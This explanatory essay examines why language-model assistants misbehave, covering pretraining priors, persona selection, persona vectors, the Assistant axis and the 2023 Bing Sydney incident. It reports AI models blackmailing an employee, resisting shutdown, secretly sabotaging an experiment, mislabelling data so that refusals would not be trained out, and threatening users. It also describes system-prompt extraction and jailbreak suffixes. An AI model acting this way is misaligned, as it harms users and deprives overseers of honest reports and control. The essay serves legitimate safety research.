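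The size of the models and the form of the test limit what the study can show. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, could not afford to repeat each run, and measured answers to written questions rather than actions with real tools. They also tested the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which chose the bad action 15% of the time with no system prompt, close to the 13% rate of their own best model. So a model can do well on this test without training on special documents about AI.

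### A weaker effect in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

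On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The effect was weaker on tests less similar to the documents. In most chat tests, the model trained on good examples scored about the same as the one trained on bad examples, and the three models' average scores across tests with tools did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on examples of well-behaved AIs.

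Blackmail was an exception. In a lightly adapted version of the 2025 scenario, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, and both did better than the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic for the model, however the AIs in them behave. Inoculation prompting, which explicitly requests unwanted behaviour during training, may draw on a similar effect. If this explanation is right, the prior matters, but the idea that a model copies the AIs in its training documents is incomplete.

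This negative result covers one set of documents and one way of using them, and OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary. It doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its principles, and the later reinforcement learning in its experiment aimed at harmlessness.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect is easy to overrate. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and argues that post-training matters much more. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. OpenAI's results fit this view. But Kutasov and colleagues claim only that a model can fall back on its prior in the few kinds of situation that post-training missed, which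 is possible even if it behaves like a helpful assistant in almost every conversation.

### Which distribution shifted?

Suppose they are right about the cause. On the standard account of distribution shift, Claude's safety training covered chats, developers then used the model as an agent, and its good behaviour did not carry over. The inputs were new, but the right answer was the same, because an assistant shouldn't threaten people whether or not it has access to email.

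Another experiment supports this account. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to their chat-based safety training. The tools weren't useful for any of the tasks, and every conversation still had a human user, but the model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Similarly, in 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested training on several distributions in the hope that a system that works on all of them will work on a new one. One of these researchers had found that this helped in speech recognition.

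Pretraining is harder to fit into the same account. Write $x$ for a situation in which an AI learns that people are about to shut it down, and $y$ for what the AI does next. Imagine that such scenes make up one in a million texts in the corpus, and that the AI fights back in 60% of them. The prediction loss then teaches

$$p_0(\text{fights back} \mid x) = 0.6$$

but the developer wants this probability to be zero in use. The statistical correction for distribution shift assumes that the two are equal. If every input in use were a scene of this kind, the correction would give each such story a weight of $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, or one million. The model would study the stories more closely and learn the 60% more accurately.

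The office robot learned how to act from only one source, which may not have prepared it for the factory. A language model has learned from at least two. Its safety training implies that it should refuse to blackmail Kyle, but the stories in its pretraining corpus imply that an AI in its position might do it. The third root covers the possibility that something goes wrong in a new setting, but it doesn't predict which source will prevail. The pretraining-prior hypothesis predicts, at least roughly, that the model will act more like the AIs in its pretraining text the less its safety training resembles the new situation.

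The resulting failure also looks different from those that Amodei and colleagues emphasised. They worried about "silent and unpredictable" bad decisions, such as a system overloading a power grid because it wrongly perceives a shortage, and about harmful actions that an agent "does not realize are harmful". The model that blackmailed Kyle correctly identified the one person it could put pressure on and the fact that would do it. Its behaviour was also roughly predictable to anyone who had read a few stories about computers that refuse to be switched off.

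The contrast isn't complete, because the robot that washes a pet with soap is also carrying out an organised routine, only in the wrong place. Amodei and colleagues knew that errors could be coherent, and wrote in their discussion of exploration that a "coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions". But in their examples the routine comes from the task the designer set, such as cleaning floors. Nobody at Anthropic set Claude the task of resisting shutdown. On the pretraining explanation, that behaviour came from text the developers had included for other reasons.

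This affects the remedy. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system in an unfamiliar setting to recognise that it might perform badly, and then act cautiously or ask a person. That works if the system can tell that the setting is unfamiliar. The blackmail scenario was unlike Claude's safety training but may have been quite like its pretraining text, so a detector for unusual inputs might miss it. But organised behaviour is easier to investigate than random error. Kutasov and colleagues could guess that a new name or a set of stories would change the model's behaviour, and then check.

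Some agent failures do fit the older description. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations from summer 2026, a model helps a company founder hide a payment to himself from investors, and its reasoning shows no sign that it has noticed the fraud. They conclude that such harmful compliance generally happened when models failed to detect the harm. The model would probably not have helped if it had understood the documents better.

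### Data that is bad for teaching a character

There is a good case that the third root also covers the blackmail failure and just needs a fuller description. Kutasov and colleagues found a gap in the training data, added data, and reduced the failure without having to replace the prediction loss. By the root test, the data had to be different, and "insufficient or poorly curated" describes it fairly well. The fallback's origin in novels would then be a detail about how this kind of system fails.

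It is unclear, though, which text counts as "poorly curated." A myth or a buggy program is a bad training example because it contains an error, but a novel about a murderous computer may contain none, and an article warning of deceptive AI may be accurate and useful. Removing such novels and articles would make a model worse informed about literature and safety research. They are bad data only if a model learns from them how an AI assistant should behave.

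The refusal transcripts create a similar difficulty. In the first set the assistant never took the unethical option, so the data was already good by the usual standard of a correct answer. Yet it helped much less than transcripts in which the assistant gave better reasons for the same choice. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the best transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's feedback training, and got worse results. They believe that this model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. The best data came from rewriting replies to match the constitution. The researchers could tell good examples from bad ones only after they had a description of the character they wanted.

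One answer is that data is good or bad only relative to a purpose. Photographs of offices can be free of errors and still be poor data for a factory robot. The 2016 scheme doesn't need a list of bad examples, because the designer knows what the system is for. Anthropic also had a purpose, and wrote it down in the constitution. If the constitution is the objective, a corpus from which an AI learns to blackmail people is poorly curated in the ordinary sense.

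The reply depends on treating the constitution as the objective, but the third root assumes a "correct formal objective". We can tell from the factory robot's reward that a strategy learned in the office is bad, but we can't tell from the prediction loss that a blackmailing AI is a bad character to learn from. If we treat the loss and its corpus as the objective, the failure counts as a wrong objective, like the myth about cracking knuckles, and the fix is still to change the text.

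That repair requires deciding what the text should teach, and the summer 2026 simulations show that "well behaved" is too vague. In several of the new failures, models acted on ethical objections. One model objected to an experiment and secretly made it ineffective. Another coached an employee to pass internal evidence to outsiders after the company had rejected a safety concern. In a third set of tests, Claude models had to label another model's refusals as failures to follow instructions. When the prompt said that honest labels would train such refusals out of future models, the Claude models often gave false labels. They did so much less often when the prompt stated the opposite consequence.

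These models look more like principled characters who take their principles too far than like the villains of science fiction, although Lynch and colleagues did not trace the behaviour to any particular training data. They also searched for dramatic failures and often adjusted the scenarios to the models being tested, so the results are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Still, a developer who added more stories about AIs with strong convictions might reduce blackmail and increase sabotage of this kind.

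Developers have an answer to this particular dilemma. Under both Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that objects to a task should raise its concerns or decline openly rather than secretly undermine the task. A developer can write training data to match, but the guidance for what to write comes from a description of the intended character, which the third root doesn't supply. An engineer following only the third root would know to add examples of AI agents with access to email, but not whether the agent in them should protest, refuse or carry on with the work.

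## How does a language model come to act as one character rather than another?

A developer who has decided how an assistant should behave still has to get a text predictor to behave that way, and to keep behaving that way as conversations change. Since 2022, several researchers have explained a model's behavior by saying that it infers from the text so far what kind of person or machine is speaking, then continues as that speaker would. If this is right, some accidents happen because the text led the model to infer the wrong speaker.

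### Guessing who is writing

A training corpus contains the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another, but most documents have one author with fairly consistent opinions. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a good predictor therefore has to infer an author's probable beliefs and goals from the start of a document. If an article begins by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the rest requires some idea of what else such an author believes.

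Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both, even where the two contradicted each other. No article named its author's type, but a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the statements it wrote were ones that type believed. The network could therefore write as an author with a particular set of beliefs, even though no single set described the network as a whole.

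In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot's base model as a simulator, an idea they credit to Janus (2022), and the characters it can produce as simulacra. On this view, the simulator has no goals of its own, but its characters can act as if they have goals.

Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a model does not commit to one character at the start of a conversation. Many characters remain possible at each point, and each new line rules some of them out. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is supposed to think of an object but never picks one, and instead gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. If the user has it regenerate the final reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They note that a model could avoid this by recording its object in hidden notes, which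 today's reasoning models can write.

The Assistant is an odd character for a language model to play, because the first developers to build one had no text by a real AI assistant to train on. The essay *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) is about this gap. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, it argues that system prompts and early post-training defined the character only loosely, and that more of its traits took shape later, as text about AI assistants entered the training data of new models.

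### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed these ideas into a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its corpus. They also argue that post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that users of an AI assistant are mainly dealing with that persona.

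According to the theory, many versions of the Assistant are possible after pretraining, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$. Training on that pair raises the probability of versions that would answer $x$ with $y$ and lowers the probability of the others.

A training example's effect therefore depends on what the response implies about the speaker. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret. The developer could train the model to say that it has no system prompt or that it can't disclose the prompt. The first reply is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

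Statements about a character can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. This is hard to explain as a rewarded habit, because nobody had rewarded German answers.

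Some other evidence is more anecdotal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal. Because the opening phrase already implied a secret goal, the test doesn't show that the model had one, but it does suggest that the model's answer came from that kind of writing.

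Marks and colleagues' theory allows that post-training can teach skills no character in the corpus had, such as using Anthropic's format for calling tools. It also allows that the Assistant can vary between contexts, because post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants. A model can also stop playing any character. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a common placeholder in code, it continued what looked like a Python script. Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas account for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour.

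### Updating on a conversation

If post-training leaves a range of characters, the text of a conversation can still shift the balance between them. Let $c$ be a character, $x_{<t}$ the text so far, and $x_t$ the next token. An ideal predictor of text written by such characters would use

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_c P(c \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

This is an average of what each character would write, weighted by how probable that character is. After each token, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

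$$P(c \mid x_{\leq t}) \propto P(c \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

With only two characters, a hostile one $H$ and the Assistant $A$, the rule is easiest to use in the form of odds. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the exchanges so far, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(A \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(A)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid H, e_{<i})}{P(e_i \mid A, e_{<i})}$$

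The first fraction on the right is the odds after training, before the conversation starts. Each later fraction compares how likely an exchange would be with each character.

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the odds of the hostile character start at 1 to 99, and a hostile exchange is twice as likely with that character as with the Assistant.

| Hostile exchanges | Odds of the hostile character | Probability |
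|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

Every exchange is equally strong evidence, but the first raises the probability by one percentage point and the seventh by 17 points. A developer who tested only short conversations would see almost nothing wrong.

More post-training would give limited protection. If it reduced the hostile character's starting odds to 1 in 10,000, that character would become the more probable one after fourteen hostile exchanges instead of seven. But a friendly exchange that is twice as likely with the Assistant as with the hostile character cancels out a hostile one.

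### Why a model's own lines count as evidence

The model's own replies affect what it says next, as the user's messages do. The software adds each token the model produces to the context, and the model predicts the next token from everything there. In the pretraining corpus, a speaker's earlier lines were good evidence of what that speaker would say later, so training on prediction taught the model to use them.

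Human actors who say the wrong line know that it was a slip, but a chatbot that happens to sample a rude reply usually continues from the text alone, which is the same as if a rude character had written it. Suppose the hostile character starts with a probability of 1% and the Assistant with 99%, and an openly hostile reply is fifty times more likely from the hostile character. If the model produces such a reply, the odds of the hostile character rise from 1:99 to 50:99, which is a probability of about 34%.

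This doesn't mean that every long conversation will turn hostile by itself. If the model samples $x$, its next reply, from its own predictions, then on average the probability of the hostile character stays the same:

$$\sum_x P(x)\, P(H \mid x) = \sum_x P(H)\, P(x \mid H) = P(H)$$

A hostile reply makes the hostile character much more probable, but ordinary replies are much more common and each makes it slightly less probable. With sampling alone, about 1% of conversations would settle on the hostile character and the rest on the Assistant. Andreas's network behaved roughly like this. Its training corpus came from three types of author in equal numbers, and 31% of the articles it wrote fitted the first type, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third.

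Most conversations move away from the Assistant only when something else pushes them, such as the system prompt, a document or the user. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a prompt's description of a character is short, and that a long conversation can extend or overwrite it. Users may do this without meaning to, and a rude reply from the model can provoke an angry message that pushes the model further. Shanahan and colleagues mention the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 as a case where conversation drew out a character that nobody had intended.

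### Traits inside the network

The formula describes an ideal predictor, but a real network might work quite differently, so researchers have looked inside models for signs that they represent characters at all.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. They called this direction a persona vector. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

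Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method in detail. Researchers write one set of prompts that bring out a trait and another set that suppress it. A second model judges the replies, and the researchers keep those that are coherent and show the intended behaviour. They average the activations over each group, giving $\bar{h}^+$ and $\bar{h}^-$, and subtract:

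$$v = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-$$

To test whether the direction $v$ affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Adding the vector for evil makes the model's replies more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. *Where is the Mind?* reports that the vectors also predict how a model's personality shifts when developers train it on a narrow task, as happens in emergent misalignment.

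If post-training created persona vectors, that would count against the theory that it selects from existing characters. To test this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, although they pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final vectors was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

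The traits appeared at different times. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in a second model, Apertus-8B.

This is good evidence that post-training builds characters partly from what the model learned in pretraining. But an evil direction represents a trait, which many characters could share. Both models were also small. The experiment shows that a researcher can steer a finished assistant with a vector from earlier in its training, but not that the assistant's behaviour normally depends on such a vector.

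### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for whole characters instead of single traits. They told each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

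The main direction was similar in all three models. Roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. When a model answered as itself, its activations lay close to the professional end of this direction but much nearer the middle of the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles. The axis measures how far a model is behaving as its usual self.

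Moving the activations along this axis changed what the models wrote. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers moved its activations away from the Assistant, it described being born in São Paulo. Moving the activations further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The axis also affected base models. Lu and colleagues took it from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer about religious or spiritual purposes. They conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being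 an AI. The test shows that the direction already had a meaning in the base models, but because the axis came from the finished models, it doesn't show that this direction was the most important one in the base models.

### Drift away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also measured how a model's position on the axis changed during conversations. They had other AI models play the users, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature and awareness.

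In some of these conversations, the models gave seriously harmful responses as they drifted. Qwen encouraged a simulated user to withdraw from other people and promised to be a permanent companion. Llama ended up supporting another simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The simulated users had not asked the models to play a different character.

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues measured the connection between drift and harm. They gave each model a role and an innocent question, recorded where its answer fell on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. Models gave harmful second answers more often when their first answers were further from the Assistant. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The specific role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon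 gave more harmful answers.

The drift results match the doubling example only loosely. In that example, evidence builds up over the whole conversation, but Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the latest message. That message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The conversation's history could still have an indirect effect, because later messages depend on what came before them, but one message can apparently move the model a long way.

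Ordinary requests can also move a model back toward the Assistant character. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After the user made several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs.

Lu and colleagues mention another possible reason for drift. Li and colleagues found that when a system prompt sets the character, the model attends less to the prompt as the conversation grows, and acts less like the character. This can't explain the drift in the therapy and philosophy conversations, because those models had no system prompt.

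### What counts as a persona selection failure

The candidate fourth root, persona selection failure, is unintended harm that occurs because context or training led a model to act as a different character from the one its designer intended. In the root test, we keep the weights and the task the same and ask whether the harm would vanish if the model acted as the intended character.

"Took itself to be" is shorthand and doesn't require the model to have a self. If $c^*$ is the intended character, the test is to replace the average over characters with the single term $P(x_t \mid c^*, x_{<t})$ and see what the model would then write. The weights and the task stay fixed, so the model gains no new skills and the user still wants the same thing.

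This test separates a persona selection failure from a lack of skill. When GPT-3 got 1241 × 123 wrong, playing a more careful assistant would not have taught it to multiply. The test also separates a persona selection failure from a misread instruction. In the experiments where two of a program's tests were wrong, the models revised correct programs because they thought they had misunderstood the problem. An assistant could make that mistake and still be helpful and honest.

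Codex wrote buggier code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, even though it had the skill to do better. The buggy examples made a careless programmer a more probable author. If we take the intended character to be a careful programmer, much of this gap counts as a persona selection failure.

Lu and colleagues came close to carrying out the test with a technique called activation capping. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $v$ the Assistant axis, and $\tau$ a minimum position on it. They replaced $h$ with

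$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The formula raises the model's position $\langle h, v \rangle$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The prompt and the weights stay the same. Lu and colleagues tried this on 1,100 prompts that told Qwen and Llama to play characters willing to help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the therapy-like conversations with capping, the models suggested seeking support from other people.

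These prompts were deliberate attacks, which count as misuse, but the replayed conversations were closer to accidents. In both, keeping a model near the Assistant removed much of the harm. The 60% figure may somewhat overstate the effect, since the researchers tried many settings and reported the best. The axis may also represent harmlessness itself as well as the Assistant's identity. Capping might then reduce harm directly, and the result would be weaker evidence about which character the model was playing.

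Changing the AI's name to Claude in the research sabotage scenario was a cruder version of the same test. It removed some of the harm but left much of it. The name may not have been enough to bring out the intended character, or training may have produced a Claude that differed from the one Anthropic intended. Because of the second possibility, the test has to refer to the character the designer intended, not to whatever the model has learned to associate with the name.

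Somebody therefore has to describe the intended character in advance. If we define it afterwards as a character that would never have done the harm, every accident counts as a persona selection failure. The classification also depends on whose intention we use. The operator of the matplotlib agent had described it as a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions. If that was the intended character, the agent may have played it faithfully, and the fault was in the description. If the intended character was the helpful assistant that the model's developer had trained, the operator's description led the model to play a different one, and the attack on Shambaugh looks like a persona selection failure.

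### Does a character explain anything?

Saying that a model was rude because it was playing a rude character may only restate that it was rude. The word "character" is also vague. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that nobody has precisely defined a persona in a language model and that researchers use the term interchangeably with traits, roles and characters. Marks and colleagues list a precise definition among the things their theory still needs.

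Shanahan and colleagues would partly accept the objection. They offer role-play as a vocabulary that helps people predict a chatbot's behaviour without treating it as human, and they take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally.

Marks and colleagues go further and point to evidence that a model uses the same internal representations when it plays the Assistant and when it processes stories about people. Persona vectors and the Assistant axis also let researchers take measurements before harm occurs. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, an answer to an innocent question helped predict how the model would respond to a harmful one. Merely redescribing the model's behavior could not provide that prediction. However, as the comparison of the angel and the demon shows, the axis can indicate that a model has stopped acting as the Assistant but not which character it is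 playing instead.

The theory also makes predictions about training. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of person would give a certain response, and expecting a model trained on it to become more like that person in other ways. They cite a model that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained to use old-fashioned names for birds. It began to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. An explanation that mentioned only bird names would not have predicted this. But what a response implies about the speaker is often much less clear. Insecure code might come from someone malicious, sarcastic or incompetent, and these people would behave differently in other situations.

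### Mistakes that no character would make

Some errors are hard to attribute to any character. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. People seldom contradict themselves about simple sums, but when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct.

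Marks and colleagues reply that a character can only be as good as its author. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. They think most of the odd errors are of the second kind, where the model tries to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability. For the sum, they suggest that the model combined the idea that the Assistant is knowledgeable with the conflicting idea that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

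This reply makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and any other behaviour can be attributed to the model's limits. However, Marks and colleagues say that text serving a purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory, as when a novelist hides coded messages in dialogue. An ordinary arithmetic mistake is weak evidence either way.

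The root test can classify these errors even if the theory can't explain them. If a model would still get the sum wrong while playing the intended assistant, the error is not a persona selection failure, and faulty learning is the better diagnosis.

Some attacks combine the two. Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string carries any information about the Assistant's character. They think it exploits a defect in the network to make the reply begin with agreement, such as "Sure, here's". The model's own words are then evidence that the speaker is willing to help, and the model continues as that speaker would.

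## What went wrong with Bing's Sydney, and which root explains it?

Shanahan and colleagues cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of a conversation drawing out a character nobody had intended. In February 2023 the chatbot threatened several of its first users and told one that it loved him. People have since blamed long conversations, hurried training, the chatbot's hidden instructions and the text it found about itself online, and these explanations point to different roots. Microsoft and OpenAI never published a full account of the training, but the public record is detailed enough to test some of them.

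### The launch and the threats

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February and suggested using it to plan an anniversary trip or check whether an Ikea loveseat would fit in a Honda Odyssey. Its chat mode ran on an OpenAI model. Within two days, two students, Kevin Liu and Marvin von Hagen, had got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which contained its internal code name, Sydney, and included an instruction not to disclose it. Von Hagen posted the prompt's rules on Twitter.

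Five days later, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post, and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It also told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected this exchange and ten others in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). He wrote that he couldn't be certain every example was real, but that they shared features, such as repetition, that a human would find hard to fake.

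In another example, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted the year was 2022, suggested the user's phone might have a virus, and said, "You have not been a good user". Elsewhere, it told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, expose and ruin him, and accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s.

The chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* on 14 February, during a two-hour conversation. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (2024), Roose later called the evening the strangest first date of his life. When Roose asked about its "shadow self" during the conversation, the chatbot listed destructive fantasies, including making a deadly virus. It also told him that he didn't love his wife and should be with it instead.

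An accident in the 2016 sense requires only unintended harm, and the chatbot caused some when it accused a journalist of murder, even though it had no means of carrying out its threats. A reader of Hubinger's post objected that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without planning anything, so such sentences are poor evidence of misalignment. Hubinger replied that he had used a standard similar to the 2016 one, judging the chatbot against what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted.

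### Earlier trials in India and Indonesia

Microsoft had been testing chatbots called Sydney long before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The first version used an older model called Turing-Megatron, and Microsoft began testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 only in late 2022. Most of that year's feedback is therefore little evidence about the model Microsoft launched.

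At least one user had also complained on Microsoft's support forum, in November 2022, that the chatbot was misbehaving, and included a conversation. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that no one would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". Nobody outside Microsoft can verify the conversation, but its style closely resembles the exchanges of February 2023. If it is genuine, the chatbot was hostile before there was any press coverage of Sydney for it to find.

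### Microsoft's explanation

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up. It acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't encounter it.

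On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that very long chats confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a later post, Microsoft described the trouble as "a handful of cases" and said internal testing would not typically find such long chats. By then many users were asking for longer conversations. Microsoft first raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported, and eventually allowed 30 turns per session.

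Parakhin gave a more specific explanation, saying that a "tagging issue" made the model mix up who had said what. If the conversation was an argument, the model would continue it. Users could exploit this by writing very rude or strange messages for several turns, until the model began predicting what the user would say next instead of replying. Starting a new session fixed the problem.

The success of shorter sessions doesn't show which explanation is right, because a fresh start removes the confusion, the quarrel and any hostile character all at once. Microsoft also rewrote the system prompt at about the same time, telling the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience.

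### What was different about the training?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, rarely threatened anyone unless a user asked it to play a villain. Hubinger was surprised at how much worse Bing's chatbot was. He raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing used a larger model and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

In the discussion that followed, Hubinger added several less alarming possibilities. Microsoft and OpenAI might have done little or no training on human feedback (RLHF), used different raters, or given the raters different instructions. The same procedure might have produced a different character by chance. The model might have had a different structure, for example if the developers had compressed a larger model to save money. Or the training might have optimized too strongly for a reward, since Sydney's personality resembled that of other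 over-trained models Hubinger had seen. Another participant suggested that the developers had deliberately trained a different character and chosen its traits badly.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued for the first possibility. In his view, Bing's chatbot was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hastily trained on sample dialogues, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had become unexpectedly popular, and Microsoft had about ten weeks to respond. Training on sample dialogues is quick and simple, whereas RLHF requires many ratings and considerable expertise.

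Gwern's main evidence was Microsoft's description of its safety work. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering, said that Microsoft was working with OpenAI "to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". She described a system in which the model played a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. The model then labelled those conversations using guidelines written for expert linguists, so that engineers could find defects. She didn't mention RLHF, but this is weak evidence because "fine-tuning" can include RLHF and a launch presentation leaves out many technical details.

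Gwern later wrote that his guess had been confirmed, but different parts of it have very different support.

| Claim | Who supports it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| The model was an early GPT-4 | Microsoft, in March 2023 | A public statement by the company |
| OpenAI warned that the model needed more training | Unnamed people quoted by the *Wall Street Journal* | A press report that doesn't say what kind of training |
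| Microsoft launched it without RLHF | Gwern | An inference from the warning, the behaviour and Bird's talk |

According to the *Journal*, OpenAI advised Microsoft to move more slowly and warned that it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Gwern took this as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The warning supports the broader claim that the model needed more work, but that work could have been supervised training on better dialogues instead of RLHF.

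A later *New Yorker* article by Charles Duhigg contradicts the claim about RLHF. It describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, and names the technique as RLHF. Gwern suspected that Duhigg's sources at Microsoft had merged work done before the launch with repairs made afterwards, but allowed that Microsoft might have used RLHF so badly that nobody noticed. On 1 March 2023, Parakhin said that Bing's new choice of chat modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF within a month of the launch, but not whether it had used it before the launch.

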